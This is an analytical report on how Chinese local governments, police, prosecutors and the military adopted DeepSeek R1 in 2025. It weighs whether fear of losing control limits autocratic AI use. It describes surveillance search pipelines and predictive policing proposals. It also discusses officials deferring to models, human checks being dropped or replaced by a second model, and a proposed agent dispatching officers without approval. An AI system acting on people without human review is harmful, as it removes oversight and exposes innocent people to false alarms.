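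The same difference in effort exists in an office that uses DeepSeek. According to Sixth Tone, an official in Shenzhen's Futian district said the model could produce labour arbitration documents in one second, but checking such a document still means reading the case. Niu adds that an official who wrongly overrides the system bears the full blame, while one who follows it can blame the system for a mistake. Some Chinese journalists had already used DeepSeek this way. In March 2025 Elephant News, a provincial state outlet, asked the model what a prominent commentator's tax evasion case meant and published the answer word for word, with no analysis of its own.

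The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised trial that supports the point about effort. In the trial, 2,784 people worked on a labelling task with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when correcting took extra work, and when they had a more favourable view of AI. The second result matters in cities where the party chief has just told everyone to embrace the technology.

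But some people defer to machines less than others. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US military academy at West Point were less likely than the general public to follow an AI system's wrong advice on easy identification tasks, with odds roughly 60 percent lower after adjusting for other factors. Training may explain the difference, or the academy may select unusually careful people. Either way, an organisation can probably make its staff more likely to question a model through training or selection.

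In Niu's history, the Ming secretaries gained great influence over the emperor's decisions, but none of them took his throne. Unchecked advice can therefore shift power without producing the coup that autocrats are supposed to fear, and a ruler watching for a coup might not notice the shift. This history is consistent with the reply that officials intended DeepSeek to be only an assistant, but it gives good reason to doubt that they would keep using it that way.

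### Where the two sides disagree

Much of the disagreement depends on how much officials used the model. If most tried DeepSeek once and went back to their old habits, the rush shows that they were willing to announce AI but is little evidence that they were willing to depend on it. Outsiders have few ways to find out. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (Atkinson and O'Bryan, 2026) looked for traces of AI-assisted writing in ten series of public documents from American and Chinese government-related sources. It found almost none in 2021 and statistically significant signs in four of the ten by 2026. The method can detect help with writing, but not whether a model influenced a decision.

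It also matters whether police used DeepSeek only for paperwork or let it influence whom they investigated, and which fear the safeguards around the model were meant to address.

AI agents should provide the clearest test of which side is right, because software that can send messages, change records or issue orders is no longer much like a simple tool. If officials welcomed agents as quickly as they welcomed R1, it would be hard to argue that fear of losing control was holding them back.

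## Why local officials moved fast and how much they used the model

The local officials who installed DeepSeek had little reason to share any fear of AI that national leaders felt. What we can conclude about fear from the rush to install it depends on what Beijing was asking for at the time, what local officials stood to gain, and how much their staff used the model afterwards.

### Signals from above

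Premier Li Qiang launched the "AI+" initiative in March 2024 in his Government Work Report, the government's annual statement of its priorities. The initiative promotes adding AI to existing industries and services and, according to the Jamestown Foundation, also covers "social governance", the party's term for keeping order and resolving disputes. Xi Jinping met DeepSeek's founder on 17 February 2025. In his work report the following month, Li promised support for the "extensive application" of large models. Thome notes that every work report since 2018 had mentioned AI, but this was the first to mention large models.

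The first local officials to adopt R1 acted before Xi's meeting and the work report that Li delivered weeks later, so they were not responding to either. Longgang put R1 online on 8 February, Zhengzhou's party chief gave his orders on 15 February, and at least eight cities had made announcements by the day of the meeting. These early adopters could have been responding to "AI+", which was eleven months old. Shenzhen also had its own plan. In December 2024, a month before R1's release, it promised up to 50 million yuan a year to open up uses for AI, including in public services, according to the Legislative Council Secretariat. R1 gave such places a cheap and popular way to carry out a policy they already had. The meeting and the March report better explain why other places followed.

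None of these signals required districts to install DeepSeek. *Laboratories of Autocracy* (Luo, Wang and Yang, 2025) explains that most central directives in China let local governments decide whether and when to take part. When a directive is vague, officials who do not know what Beijing will count as success can at least show that they have started, which favours a quick and visible response.

### What promotion rewards

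The economists Luo, Wang and Yang also provide the best evidence on what officials gain by following such signals. They collected 3.7 million Chinese policy documents and government work reports, identified 115,679 separate policies from 2004 to 2020, and traced where each began and how it spread. Over the whole period, 82 percent of the policies that local governments carried out had started locally. Until about 2013, the party tended to promote officials who pioneered new policies, but afterwards it promoted those who most actively carried out policies from above. The share of top-down policies in local governments' work rose by 40 percent, and the rate at which local governments adopted them nearly tripled.

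Ambitious officials in 2025 therefore had good reason to link their cities to "AI+" as soon as possible. Luo and colleagues also found that officials competing for the same posts avoid copying each other's policies, because doing so gives a rival the credit. This reluctance largely disappears when a policy comes from the central government. That may help explain why DeepSeek spread so easily between rival cities, since no mayor had created R1 and a city that copied Shenzhen could say it was following the central government.

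This is an inference from a study that ends in 2020 and covers policies, not software. Nobody has shown that installing R1 helped anyone's career, and no published study seems to have tested which cities adopted DeepSeek first, or why. The effect of ambition would be hard to isolate because the early adopters had other advantages. Shenzhen, for example, had money, a government cloud and officials who had used AI for more than a year. A researcher would have to compare cities with similar resources whose leaders had different prospects of promotion.

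If the pattern does apply to AI, adoption would have been wasteful as well as fast, with some offices installing DeepSeek before they had a use for it. Luo and colleagues found that industrial policies from the central government suited local conditions less well than locally designed ones and did less for growth.

Local leaders can also report success in AI without showing that their officials use it. Huanqiu's *拼抢新赛道!2026年各地拓展“人工智能+”有何新动向?* (2026) surveyed the work reports that local governments presented in early 2026, many of which featured AI prominently. The 2025 achievements it highlighted were about industry and don't depend on officials using AI. Beijing had the most registered AI models in the country, and Zhejiang's core AI companies had revenue of about 680 billion yuan.

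### Complaints from companies that sell to governments

Some people in the Chinese AI industry said early on that this was happening. Li and colleagues at People's Zhongke were the bluntest, describing a pattern of "you launch, so I launch" (你上我也上). By their account, some local governments spent heavily on DeepSeek and the hardware to run it before working out what they needed, then found that the model did not fit their other systems or that they had little use for it. AI was also changing so quickly that an office without a long-term plan might have to upgrade or even rebuild its system within months.

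Li and colleagues described some offices where an AI system greatly shortened parts of the process for handling applications for official approval. But the offices had to create new posts for people to review its output, and the total cost rose. An office that measured only the faster steps would have reported a success. Li and colleagues blamed such misjudgements on the pursuit of short-term political achievements, which fits the research on promotion.

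The article names no office and gives no figures, and it ends by recommending a customer-service program from its authors' company. It says the program runs on limited computing power and gives more trustworthy answers, which would address the faults it has just described. The authors therefore had an interest in persuading governments that installing DeepSeek was not enough, but they had no interest in disparaging DeepSeek, because the program uses it alongside the company's own model.

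Other suppliers made the same argument. Wang Lei, who chairs the start-up Beijing Wenge Technology, told Ma that real gains in efficiency require another layer of software that fits the model to local policies, followed by extensive testing. His company makes such software. He compared DeepSeek on its own to a computer that has Windows but no Word or WeChat. Yuan Yue, the chairman of a data company, warned governments against building systems and neglecting their use, in a collection of views on city government from Peking University (2025). He also wanted them to set aside money for data and algorithms.

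People without a product to sell reached similar conclusions. The Jamestown Foundation analysis described some local experiments as attention-seeking and suggested they might be more symbolic than substantive. By October 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China was warning government agencies against adopting models indiscriminately, which suggests that careless adoption was a real problem and not just a sales pitch. Neither source indicates how common it was.

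### What the sellers of DeepSeek machines saw

Sales are a rough measure of how much officials used the model. Many Chinese organisations bought DeepSeek as an "all-in-one machine", a server with the model already installed. *The latest notes on DeepSeek's all-in-one machine* (Zhao, 2025), published in July 2025 by the Chinese technology outlet Leiphone, reported on what had happened to this market.

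In February and March, buyers could hardly get the machines. The price of one common type, built around Nvidia's H20 chips, rose from 1.3 million yuan to around 1.5 million in two months, and some customers bought from whichever supplier had stock. Demand fell from April. One salesman said enquiries had dropped from hundreds a day to little more than ten. Typical budgets shrank to between 200,000 and 400,000 yuan, too little for the full R1. By the summer, the remaining buyers were mostly universities, local companies and the governments of smaller cities.

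Of the many suppliers Zhao asked, only one had a repeat customer, a research institute that bought two more machines. Even the leading manufacturers shipped the accompanying software with only 10 to 20 percent of their machines. According to Zhao, this was because state-owned companies, governments and financial institutions were trying to complete a deployment task and cared mainly about whether they had a machine. One dealer had sold 20 or 30 and knew of one in real use, at a trading company with hundreds of shops. The company used it for customer service, which let each employee there look after four or five shops instead of one or two.

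Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who translated the article, summed up China's adoption of DeepSeek as "shallow, narrow, and slow" in the title of an issue of his newsletter, ChinAI. He stressed the gap between press releases and working systems. Suppliers often advertised that an application ran on their machines about a month before it did.

Zhao's evidence is the best available on this question, but it comes from salespeople, some of them identified by pseudonyms, and it covers companies and hospitals as well as governments. An office that bought a server in March would not normally need another by July, even if it used the first one every day. Some of the best-known adopters also did not depend on these machines. Shenzhen ran R1 on its municipal cloud and gave every agency access, so its agencies' use of the model would not appear in the sales figures.

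The missing software is stronger evidence of limited use, because without a program that connects R1 to an office's documents and procedures, officials have little more than a chat window. Some large customers buy their software separately, but one software company told Zhao that only about 5 percent of enquiries about these machines led to a sale.

An earlier national campaign had also left hardware idle. Thome writes that investors announced more than 500 data centres in the two years after Beijing adopted a national computing plan in 2022. The investors included a maker of the food additive MSG and a textile company, and many of the centres stood unused in March 2025. Local governments and companies had rushed to build computing capacity before DeepSeek became popular, which suggests that the rush to adopt it had more to do with how China responds to national campaigns than with attitudes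 to AI.

### Futian's figures

Futian, the Shenzhen district that introduced 70 "AI employees" in February 2025, published more detailed results than most local governments. State media repeated these results often, but the percentages, though impressive, are not very informative.

The "employees" are 70 user accounts, according to the Legislative Council Secretariat. Futian assigned them to 240 "scenarios", or kinds of task, such as correcting documents and finding companies that might invest in the district. Official lists of scenarios sometimes include systems that are not yet in use. The city of Shenzhen's list, *政务领域人工智能应用场景清单*, includes a service to advise roughly 500,000 people involved in labour disputes, and describes part of what the service will do "once built". All 240 of Futian's scenarios may have been running, but the number does not measure how often anyone used them.

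Sixth Tone's *As DeepSeek Expands, China's Cities Roll Out 'AI Public Servants'* reports the district's claim that accuracy in sorting residents' requests rose from 70 to 95 percent. If every wrongly sorted request goes to the wrong office, misdirected requests would fall from 300 to 50 per 1,000, and far fewer residents would have to wait while one office passes their complaint to another.

The size of the improvement depends on the starting point, and Futian did not explain where its 70 percent starting figure came from. It could describe staff working by hand, older software, or the district's earlier Pangu model. Staff at Liaoning's hotline picked the right department about 85 percent of the time without DeepSeek. If Futian had also started at 85 percent, misrouted requests would have fallen from 150 to 50 per 1,000, a drop of 100 instead of 250. The comparison is rough because Liaoning's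 task may have been easier or harder.

Somebody also has to find the remaining 50 errors. If an official needs 30 seconds to check each request, checking all 1,000 takes 500 minutes, or more than eight hours. When 300 requests are wrong, finding each error takes less than two minutes on average, but when only 50 are wrong it takes ten. As a model improves, checking becomes less rewarding, and officials have more reason to stop. Futian's rules require a person to confirm the output, but the district did not publish how long this takes or how often people change the answer.

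Its claim that review time fell by 90 percent applies only to a tool that corrects the format of official documents, such as their layout, and not their content. If a document takes five hours to write and approve, including 20 minutes to check the format, a 90 percent cut in checking time would save 18 minutes, or 6 percent of the total. The saving would be larger in an office that mostly checks other people's documents.

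News outlets also reported the same results differently. Shenzhen Daily's *DeepSeek-powered services accelerate smart governance* (2025) gave 95 percent accuracy in formatting and listed errors below 5 percent separately, though this is much the same result. Sixth Tone wrote that preparing a customised document now took minutes instead of five days, while Shenzhen Daily applied the same figures to customising administrative services, which could be a very different task.

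All of these figures come from the district, and no outside body is known to have checked them. Ma published the district's figure for the fall in review time on 5 March, 15 days after the AI employees started work. The district must therefore have measured it over a very short period, in tests before the launch, or on the older Pangu system. If it was measured on Pangu, little of the fall would be due to DeepSeek. The tools may well have been useful, since language models are good at formatting and sorting, but the published figures cannot show how much time Futian's officials saved.

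### Better signs of use

The Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court introduced its own AI system in June 2024, before R1 existed, and has published figures on its use. By March 2025, the Legislative Council Secretariat reports, the system had carried out 4.74 million instructions, helped judges read the files of 170,000 cases and helped to draft 160,000 documents. These figures are also self-reported, but they count work that people gave to the system. Longgang and Futian publicised how many people had access, how many tasks the model could do and how accurate it was. Counts of active users, or of drafts that officials kept, would have been much better evidence of how much officials used it.

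Even good records from office servers could miss much of the use. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026), a survey of public-sector workers in four regions, found that 65 percent of its European respondents used generative AI, while only 19 percent said their organisation had adopted AI. People used consumer products instead. Chinese officials could do the same, and a county party secretary in Guangxi encouraged it by telling his staff to download DeepSeek. Supervisors in the survey were more likely than other staff to use these tools (77 percent against 62) and more optimistic about them. If Chinese offices are similar, the leaders who ordered everyone to embrace DeepSeek may have been more likely to use it than their staff were.

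Atkinson and O'Bryan's search for AI-assisted writing offers some evidence of later use. Pangram, the commercial program they used, estimates how much of a text AI wrote. By early 2026 its estimates averaged 7 percent for the six Chinese sources and 5 percent for the American ones, but the margins of error overlap so much that the two countries may not differ. The sources were central bodies and official publications, so the study does not cover the districts that rushed to install R1. Few independent tests have measured how well Pangram works in Chinese, and its maker helped fund the research.

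The highest Chinese scores included those of the Ministry of Science and Technology, at 11 percent, and the Cyberspace Administration of China, at 13 percent. The Cyberspace Administration writes many of China's rules on AI and had advised other departments not to rely on it exclusively. If the detector is right, the officials who know most about the party's worries were using AI to help write their own public documents. They may still have feared more powerful systems, but this use does not suggest that they were very nervous about language models in ordinary office work.

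### How shallow use affects the argument about fear

The evidence from 2025 suggests use varied widely. Hotlines and document offices in well-prepared places probably used DeepSeek for real work, while many other offices bought a machine and did little with it. Nobody knows how many offices belong in each group.

This makes the rush weaker evidence against the claim that fear of losing control keeps autocrats from adopting AI. A leader takes almost no risk by letting subordinates buy servers they hardly use. Beijing's tolerance of the rush would be stronger evidence if the leadership had believed that officials were coming to depend on the model, but by the summer of 2025 anyone selling the servers could have told Beijing that they were not.

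Shallow use doesn't show that local governments feared the model, either. A fearful government would have bought it late or restricted what it could do once it worked, but these governments bought early and then struggled to find a use for it. The buyers and sellers in Zhao's report complained about missing applications, poor data, slow answers and doubtful returns. When customers did raise safety, their concern was privacy. Hospitals and investment funds, which have no political power to lose, had much the same difficulties.

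The comparison with organisations that had only money at stake also weakens the claim in one respect. Zhao places governments and state-owned companies among the early buyers, and finds that smaller cities were still placing orders in July, after most buyers had lost interest.

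## What the police used DeepSeek for

Chinese police forces adopted DeepSeek within two weeks of the first civilian offices. Longgang's civilian offices put R1 online on 8 February 2025. By 20 February the police in Chengdu, the capital of Sichuan Province, had reportedly connected DeepSeek to their data centres, and a day later the police of Weiyuan, a county in Gansu Province, announced their own DeepSeek platform. If the claim about fear were right, we would expect organisations with weapons and secret files to have adopted it much later.

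Beijing also had a reason to welcome AI in policing. In *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, a report for the American research institute RAND, Rinaldi and Mei (2026) argue that Xi Jinping has centralised political authority over internal security without unifying the fragmented bureaucracy that carries it out. They describe AI as a workaround, designed partly to let the centre see more. On this view, AI helps an autocrat monitor subordinates who might threaten him.

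Early adoption by the police is evidence against the claim, but its strength depends on what they let the model do. A few uses were routine, more were pilots, and many were only announced.

### Answering questions and writing reports

The best-documented routine use of DeepSeek is an enquiry service that police in Yongchuan, a district of Chongqing, run on their WeChat account. The service gives the model almost no authority. According to the local news site Yongchuanwang (2025), a resident who reports that another car is blocking theirs receives the relevant law, the local traffic rules, a draft text message asking the owner to move it, and sometimes the location of the nearest traffic police post. The police sorted common enquiries into more than 100 types and worked with a telecoms company to build a local knowledge base. The data stays on a local network.

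By 19 April 2025 the service had answered nearly 3,000 enquiries, or about 50 a day if it had been open for two months. An officer said it had cut queues at the police counters by nearly 40 percent, which is hard to believe of such a small service unless the counters were already quiet. The reported satisfaction rate of 95 percent does not measure whether the answers were right.

Officers at one police station in Nanchang, the capital of Jiangxi Province, used DeepSeek to look up laws that applied to a family's housing dispute. The Jamestown Foundation found the story in the Nanchang police's own publicity. It describes a single use of the model, and the officers could have checked the model's answers against the published law.

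In October 2025, Cheung and Lau reported in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* that police were piloting DeepSeek to combine case data, write incident reports and advise officers on the street. They found that most police applications were still pilots, and that police mostly used DeepSeek to draft documents and do other basic tasks.

The finding about drafting is plausible but less well supported than it seems. Cheung and Lau cite Minxin Pei's book *The Sentinel State* for it, but the book came out in 2024, before R1 existed, so it cannot show what officers did with DeepSeek. It can support their point that local police work still depends heavily on manpower.

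Using DeepSeek to draft documents is also riskier in a police station than in most offices, because prosecutors and judges may rely on an incident report and other officers may later search it for leads. For example, a witness might say that a man was near a shop, and the model might write that he was in it. If a tired officer misses the mistake and signs the report, it will look like a fact the police established.

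### Searching police data

Chengdu's police gave DeepSeek a more sensitive role by connecting it to their data centres. A model that searches case files can influence which files an investigator reads, even if it has no authority over decisions. The Jamestown Foundation's brief account does not specify whether the model could only read records or also change them, which is important for judging the risk of losing control of it. Other forces were moving more slowly. In mid-March, police in Huludao, Liaoning, were still holding meetings about how to use DeepSeek.

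The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice says Chinese police use models such as DeepSeek to track suspects, detect fraud rings, link related cases and check case files for missing evidence or misapplied law. These checks could protect a suspect as well as help convict one. The institute says such work is increasingly part of everyday criminal justice, a stronger claim than Cheung and Lau's finding that most applications were pilots.

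The results of older AI systems can easily be mistaken for DeepSeek's. In January 2025 a deputy captain of criminal investigation in Kunshan, a city near Shanghai, said that "AI police" had helped to solve 609 telecoms fraud cases and recover over 32.4 million yuan. R1 only came out on 20 January, so these results must have come almost entirely from earlier software. In mid-February, Kunshan's police were still considering whether to use DeepSeek to search their data for clues, according to Báo Hải Dương's *What is China using DeepSeek for?* (2025), an article in a Vietnamese provincial newspaper.

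Weiyuan's police made a more specific claim, that their platform could "analyse suspect trajectories and vehicle characteristics" to help deploy officers, using surveillance video and sensors. *The party's AI* (2025), a report by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), includes this claim and found that many other police bureaus had made similar announcements. Hangzhou also announced in February 2025 that R1 was helping its city brain to process data. ASPI did not examine the claims in detail, and it warns that officials and suppliers both have a motive to exaggerate what their systems can do. Weiyuan's police published their claim 32 days after R1's release, so it is better evidence of their plans for the platform than of its results.

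### How a text model searches video

R1 takes in text and produces text. It cannot watch a video or recognise a face, so a police force that wants to use it with cameras has to combine it with other software. A typical arrangement works like this:

1. Vision software examines the footage and describes what it detects in short tags, such as "woman, red hat, camera 412, 14:05". Separate face-recognition software may compare the woman's face with photographs on file and add a name.
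2. The tags go into a database, where the police can combine them with other records.
3. An officer types a question in ordinary language, such as "Where did the woman in the red hat go after she left the railway station?" The language model turns it into a database query that specifies the clothing, the place and the time.
4. The database returns the matching entries, and the language model summarises them for the officer.

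Some systems use a model trained on both pictures and words to compare the officer's description directly with the images, without tags. The result looks much the same to the officer. AI Directory, a website that summarised a Financial Times report on China's newer surveillance tools, compares this kind of search to looking through a photo library made up of a city's camera feeds.

The records in the second step can be very detailed. DW, the German broadcaster, described a test version of a police dashboard from Zhangjiakou, a city near Beijing. The dashboard contained real data and could trace connections between people and record a target's train carriage and seat. But the records can also be poor. NetAskari writes in *Smart policing with Chinese characters* that many regional officers used to lack the training to enter data properly, although collection has since become denser and more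 efficient.

R1 cannot correct the vision software's mistakes because it does not receive the images. If the software tags a red scarf as a red hat, the summary will state that the woman is wearing a red hat. The officer can catch this error by watching the clip. It is much harder to notice that the search missed a clip, since nothing on the screen shows that the clip exists.

Claims that DeepSeek "analyses faces" need care because its R1 model cannot process images. Cheung and Lau write that Chinese police are embedding DeepSeek's "multimodal capabilities", its ability to handle images as well as text, in surveillance systems to analyse faces, vehicles and crowds in real time. Their source is a police journal article about the role of AI in video surveillance, which uses DeepSeek as its example. DeepSeek has made other models that process images, but a system using R1 would need another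 program to analyse them. Chinese police already had such programs. ASPI cites a 2020 report in the Ministry of Public Security's newspaper that Hangzhou's system matched a man on the street to a wanted fugitive, and that officers arrested him within 17 minutes.

R1 makes data easier to search because officers can ask questions in plain Chinese instead of needing a technician to write the query. More officers can therefore search more data more often, which could increase surveillance considerably even though the model does not itself monitor people.

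Báo Hải Dương claimed on 14 February 2025 that Longgang had used DeepSeek with 230,000 surveillance cameras to find missing people. R1 had been online in Longgang for six days at that point. The article, which was compiled from other outlets, cites *Southern Metropolis Daily*, a Guangdong newspaper, for a remark by officials, but names no source for the claim about the cameras.

The claim could be true in a limited sense if an official typed in a parent's description of a lost child and R1 turned it into a search. But Longgang was running a cluster of ten models that February, according to the Legislative Council Secretariat, so a different model may have handled even the text. The claim is best treated as an announcement, and DeepSeek's role is unknown.

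### Plans to predict trouble

Using a model for prediction would give it more influence than using it for search, because its output would determine whom the police look at. Most of the evidence for predictive use consists of proposals. China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) examined patents from Chinese companies, universities and state laboratories, and found several that mention DeepSeek or its Chinese rivals. In December 2025 the Fujian Police Academy proposed a system that would combine cameras, sound sensors and official reports to warn of a gathering crowd before it becomes a "mass incident", the official term for protests and riots. The China Media Project acknowledges that it is unclear whether the police will ever fully deploy such systems.

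A list from the city of Xiamen is even further from deployment. It contains over 100 possible government uses of AI, with contact details, presumably so that suppliers can pitch for the work. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which translated the list, notes that most of the uses are innocuous and that DeepSeek is recommended by name for a few. Several uses, mainly from district governments, are for surveillance.

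Prisons made bolder claims. In March 2025 Fujian's prison administration said it was using DeepSeek to map prisoners' characteristics, communications and family backgrounds, and to build models to predict trends in their behaviour. A compulsory drug rehabilitation centre in Wuhan said its DeepSeek platform could give real-time warnings of abnormal emotions. ASPI reports both claims but does not describe any test of either.

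The clearest case of DeepSeek being added to a system with some authority comes from Shanghai's prosecutors, who decide whether to charge the people that the police arrest. They began training language models on legal documents in 2023 and added DeepSeek in March 2025. According to a description quoted by ASPI, if the model recommends prosecution and the prosecutor intends not to prosecute, or if it recommends prison and the prosecutor prefers probation, the prosecutor must explain why and complete an approval form for a superior. In both examples, the prosecutor is more lenient than the model. If the system requires this only of more lenient prosecutors, it makes harshness the easier choice. The system contains several models, so the recommendations may or may not come from DeepSeek.

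### A proposed agent for sending out officers

*Research on the Construction of an Intelligent Agent for Precise Matching* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) proposes an AI agent that would use DeepSeek to choose which officers respond to an incident and would then send out the orders. Most of its authors work at Nanjing Police University, and Zhu works for the police in Changzhou, a city in Jiangsu Province.

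The design has three layers. The first collects reports of incidents, pictures from the scene, officers' locations and the condition of their equipment. Vision software processes the pictures, so DeepSeek again receives a description of them. In the second layer, DeepSeek identifies the type of incident and how dangerous it is. The system then finds suitable officers and equipment in a database that records each officer's skills, experience, performance and current status. The third layer sends orders to officers' devices and patrol cars, and feeds the results back so the system can adjust later choices.

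To choose between possible teams, the system calculates a score:

F = w₁A + w₂B + w₃C

A stands for response time, B for how well the officers and equipment match the incident, and C for workload. The weights w₁ to w₃ set how much each factor counts. Suppose a man with a knife is threatening people. The nearest patrol is four minutes away, and a team trained to negotiate is twelve minutes away. The system would send the patrol if response time had a high weight, or the negotiators if the match did. Choosing the weights therefore involves deciding what good policing is, but the paper gives no values for them. It also does not explain how it scores response time so that a shorter time, which is better, can be added to a higher match score.

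Ma and colleagues write that the agent would significantly improve response speed and accuracy, but they report no experiment, simulation or trial with real calls. A training programme for college students funded the project. The paper shows that people in police education were willing to imagine a machine giving orders to officers, and it describes no step at which a dispatcher approves those orders. It is not evidence that any police force had such a machine.

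### What worried police and military authors

Ma and colleagues write that biased data could distort their design's choices, that its decisions need to be easier to interpret and to trace for legal purposes, and that its ethical rules and security need more work. In *How Does DeepSeek Empower the Modernization of Public Security Work* (2025), Lin Qiwen of the People's Public Security University in Beijing is enthusiastic about DeepSeek but mentions barriers to sharing data, the algorithm's lack of transparency and the difficulty of complying with security rules. Cheung and Lau found the same concerns about data security, bias and transparency in the wider police literature.

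These worries come from people who expect to use the technology and answer for the results. If an officer arrives late, telling a court or a superior that the model chose him is a poor explanation. Lin's complaint about data sharing shows a desire to give the model more access to police data, which someone afraid of losing control would want to limit.

In about six months of Chinese military procurement documents, Cheung and Lau found dozens for tools based on DeepSeek, though the military's procurement platform posts around 25,000 notices a day. Military authors had more to fear from a bad decision, and some researchers warned that a DeepSeek model could give unstable or dangerous tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. They also criticised tests that used too few cases and results that were hard to reproduce when the network was under strain.

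Cheung and Lau's account attributes the warning about targets to V3, which it calls "the more compact" model, but DeepSeek built R1 from V3 and the two have the same number of parameters. The researchers may have meant one of the smaller models, so the warning is weak evidence about whether R1 itself would be too aggressive.

Military writers also worried that commanders could not follow the model's reasoning, which might weaken human oversight and make it unclear who was responsible for a killing. This is closer to a fear of losing control than anything in the police literature, but the danger they describe is people deferring to a system they do not understand. None of the risks in Cheung and Lau's account involves a model resisting its operators.

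The proposed remedies also address other fears better. Supporters of wide military use recommended security checks, including watermarks for tracing and stronger proof of a user's identity. These would help against spies, leaks and tampering, but they would not help a commander understand why a model chose a target. Institutions that supported DeepSeek did, however, want measures to preserve human authority when it was used. Military authors therefore asked for more caution where the stakes were higher, as the claim about fear predicts, while the armed forces kept buying.

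### Ten real threats in a million people

A police force can fully control a system and still get terrible results from it. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes one such problem, "the autocrat's calibration dilemma". A system that predicts who is dangerous needs a threshold above which it flags a person, and lowering that threshold catches more real threats but also more innocent people.

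The Chongqing-based Southwestern University of Political Science and Law has designed a system that assesses petitioners, people who bring grievances to the authorities. According to the China Media Project, it classifies a person as high-risk for spreading inflammatory comments more than three times in a month, or for reportedly not leaving home for seven days or more. The second rule could flag someone at home with a bad case of flu. Raising the limit to fourteen days would exclude most people with flu, but might miss a petitioner who had spent a week at home planning a protest.

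The problem is worst when real threats are rare. Anastasopoulos and Lian imagine a system that scans one million people, of whom ten are real threats, and is 99 percent accurate. If that means it is right about 99 percent of the threats and 99 percent of everyone else, it will flag nearly all of the ten, along with about 10,000 people who are not threats. Only about one flagged person in a thousand is a real threat. Anastasopoulos and Lian write of "thousands" of false alarms, which if anything understates the number.

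The table adds two invented systems to theirs, one with a stricter threshold and one that is far more accurate.

| System | Real threats flagged | Real threats missed | Innocent people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags 99% of threats and 1% of everyone else | About 10 | Almost none | About 10,000 |
| Flags 50% of threats and 0.1% of everyone else | 5 | 5 | About 1,000 |
| Flags 99% of threats and 0.001% of everyone else | About 10 | Almost none | About 10 |

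The stricter threshold removes nine tenths of the false alarms but misses half of the threats. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that better AI cannot remove this dilemma, because dissent is rare, people change their behaviour to avoid detection, and officials and suppliers distort the data. The last row shows that rarity alone does not make the problem insoluble, since a system that wrongly flagged only one innocent person in 100,000 would be quite usable. The other two reasons explain why a system is unlikely to become that accurate at predicting political behaviour. For example, people who know what it looks for can leave their phones at home.

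The police can also reduce false alarms by scanning fewer people. If they have a list of 1,000 suspects that includes all ten threats, the original system will wrongly flag only about ten people. This may be one reason some designs focus on particular groups. For example, a patent from a state laboratory in Henan describes a system that would track migrant workers and people on parole. But a system limited to a narrow list misses everyone outside it, and its false alarms fall on people the police already distrust.

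Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI works much better when the police know whom they are looking for. When officers search for a missing child in Longgang, they have a photograph or description to match, and an officer may spend only a few minutes checking a video clip after a wrong match. If the police used AI to decide which of Longgang's four million residents might cause trouble, the same error rate would produce about 40,000 false alarms.

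### Why human checking becomes a bottleneck

As a safeguard, an officer could check each alert before anyone acts on it. If each check took half an hour, the roughly 10,010 alerts from one scan of a million people would take about 5,000 hours, or 626 eight-hour working days. A team of ten would need around three months. If the system scanned the population every day, the police would need more than 600 officers working only on these checks.

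An officer who checked 16 alerts a day would find a real threat about once every 63 working days. That is even less rewarding than checking Futian's sorted requests, and an officer who began to skim the alerts might miss the real one.

Anastasopoulos and Lian describe the result as a bureaucratic bottleneck, in which alerts pile up and the speed that made AI attractive disappears. The police could then raise the threshold and miss more threats, hire more people and lose the savings, or stop checking some of the alerts. A language model makes the last option tempting because it could read the records behind each alert and dismiss the obvious mistakes in seconds. But one machine would then be checking another, and officers would never see the cases the second machine dismissed.

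Local officials have reasons to keep the alerts and drop the checks. Beijing judges them partly on whether they prevent protests and petitions, so missing a threat can damage their careers. A false alarm mostly harms the person it concerns, particularly if the response is a phone call or a visit instead of an arrest. During the pandemic, China's health codes triggered responses directly when a threshold was met, and some people whose code turned red had to quarantine without a clear explanation or a workable appeal.

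Police forces still present human review as the norm. Hong Kong's police, who are separate from the mainland's public security bureaus, switched on facial recognition across their camera network in November 2026. They said officers would assess anything the system flagged before deciding what to do (Zhao Yusha, *Hong Kong's AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards national security*, 2026). Police in Wuxi plan to let robots patrol residential areas independently, but the robots will report incidents to a command centre, and officers will direct operations through the robots' cameras (Beijing Review, *AI-empowered safety*, 2026).

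Some products act without waiting for human review. *How to catch a baddie* (Tay, 2026) describes a robot dog at a police technology fair in Jiangsu that fires a net at a person who raises a knife. It is trained to respond on its own to more than 200 scenarios. The argument for letting it act alone is that an attack may be over before an officer can approve the net. The robot was an exhibit, and Tay does not connect it with DeepSeek.

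Worrying about false alarms is different from fearing a loss of control. It can even make police less careful about keeping control, because a chief might buy a more accurate system and then trust it enough to remove the checks. Authorities have also removed checks on an inaccurate system. In Xinjiang, years before DeepSeek, early versions of a police platform wrongly classified some people as high-risk. According to ASPI, police had orders to follow the platform without question.

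## Safeguards at launch and the model's known faults

Local governments put safeguards around R1 when they installed it. Most protected data or established who would be responsible for mistakes, and few dealt directly with what the model wrote. Tests run in the same months showed faults in R1 that these safeguards were not designed to catch.

### Keeping data inside and outsiders out

Officials praised local deployment more than any other safeguard. Together with the separate government network, it guards against outsiders, but these measures do less to stop insiders, and a local model could even help them. Futian connected its model to a pool of 120 million pieces of government data collected over a decade, according to the Global Times article *Shenzhen Futian launches DeepSeek-based AI employees* (2025). Besides harmless policies and service guides, the pool includes past cases, which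 may contain residents' personal details. An official who wanted to sell such details might once have had to search several systems. A model that answers plain-language questions from a single pool saves that effort, unless it checks what each user is allowed to see. The article describes how Futian built the pool but mentions no such check. Li Xiaoming, who coordinates the use of Futian's government model, said in the newspaper feature *“AI数智员工”将带来哪些变革* that each department had only one or two accounts. If several officials share an account, a leak would also be harder to trace.

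### Six days of testing in Shenzhen

Shenzhen opened R1 to every agency six days after installing it. Before doing so, according to EyeShenzhen, the city tested functionality, security and performance under stress, and simulated extreme situations such as a peak in data processing. The three tests check whether features work as designed, whether someone can break in or get data out, and whether the service stays up under heavy use. A system could pass all three and still give a resident the wrong rule about housing. EyeShenzhen gives no test results, and the benefit it names is stability under heavy load.

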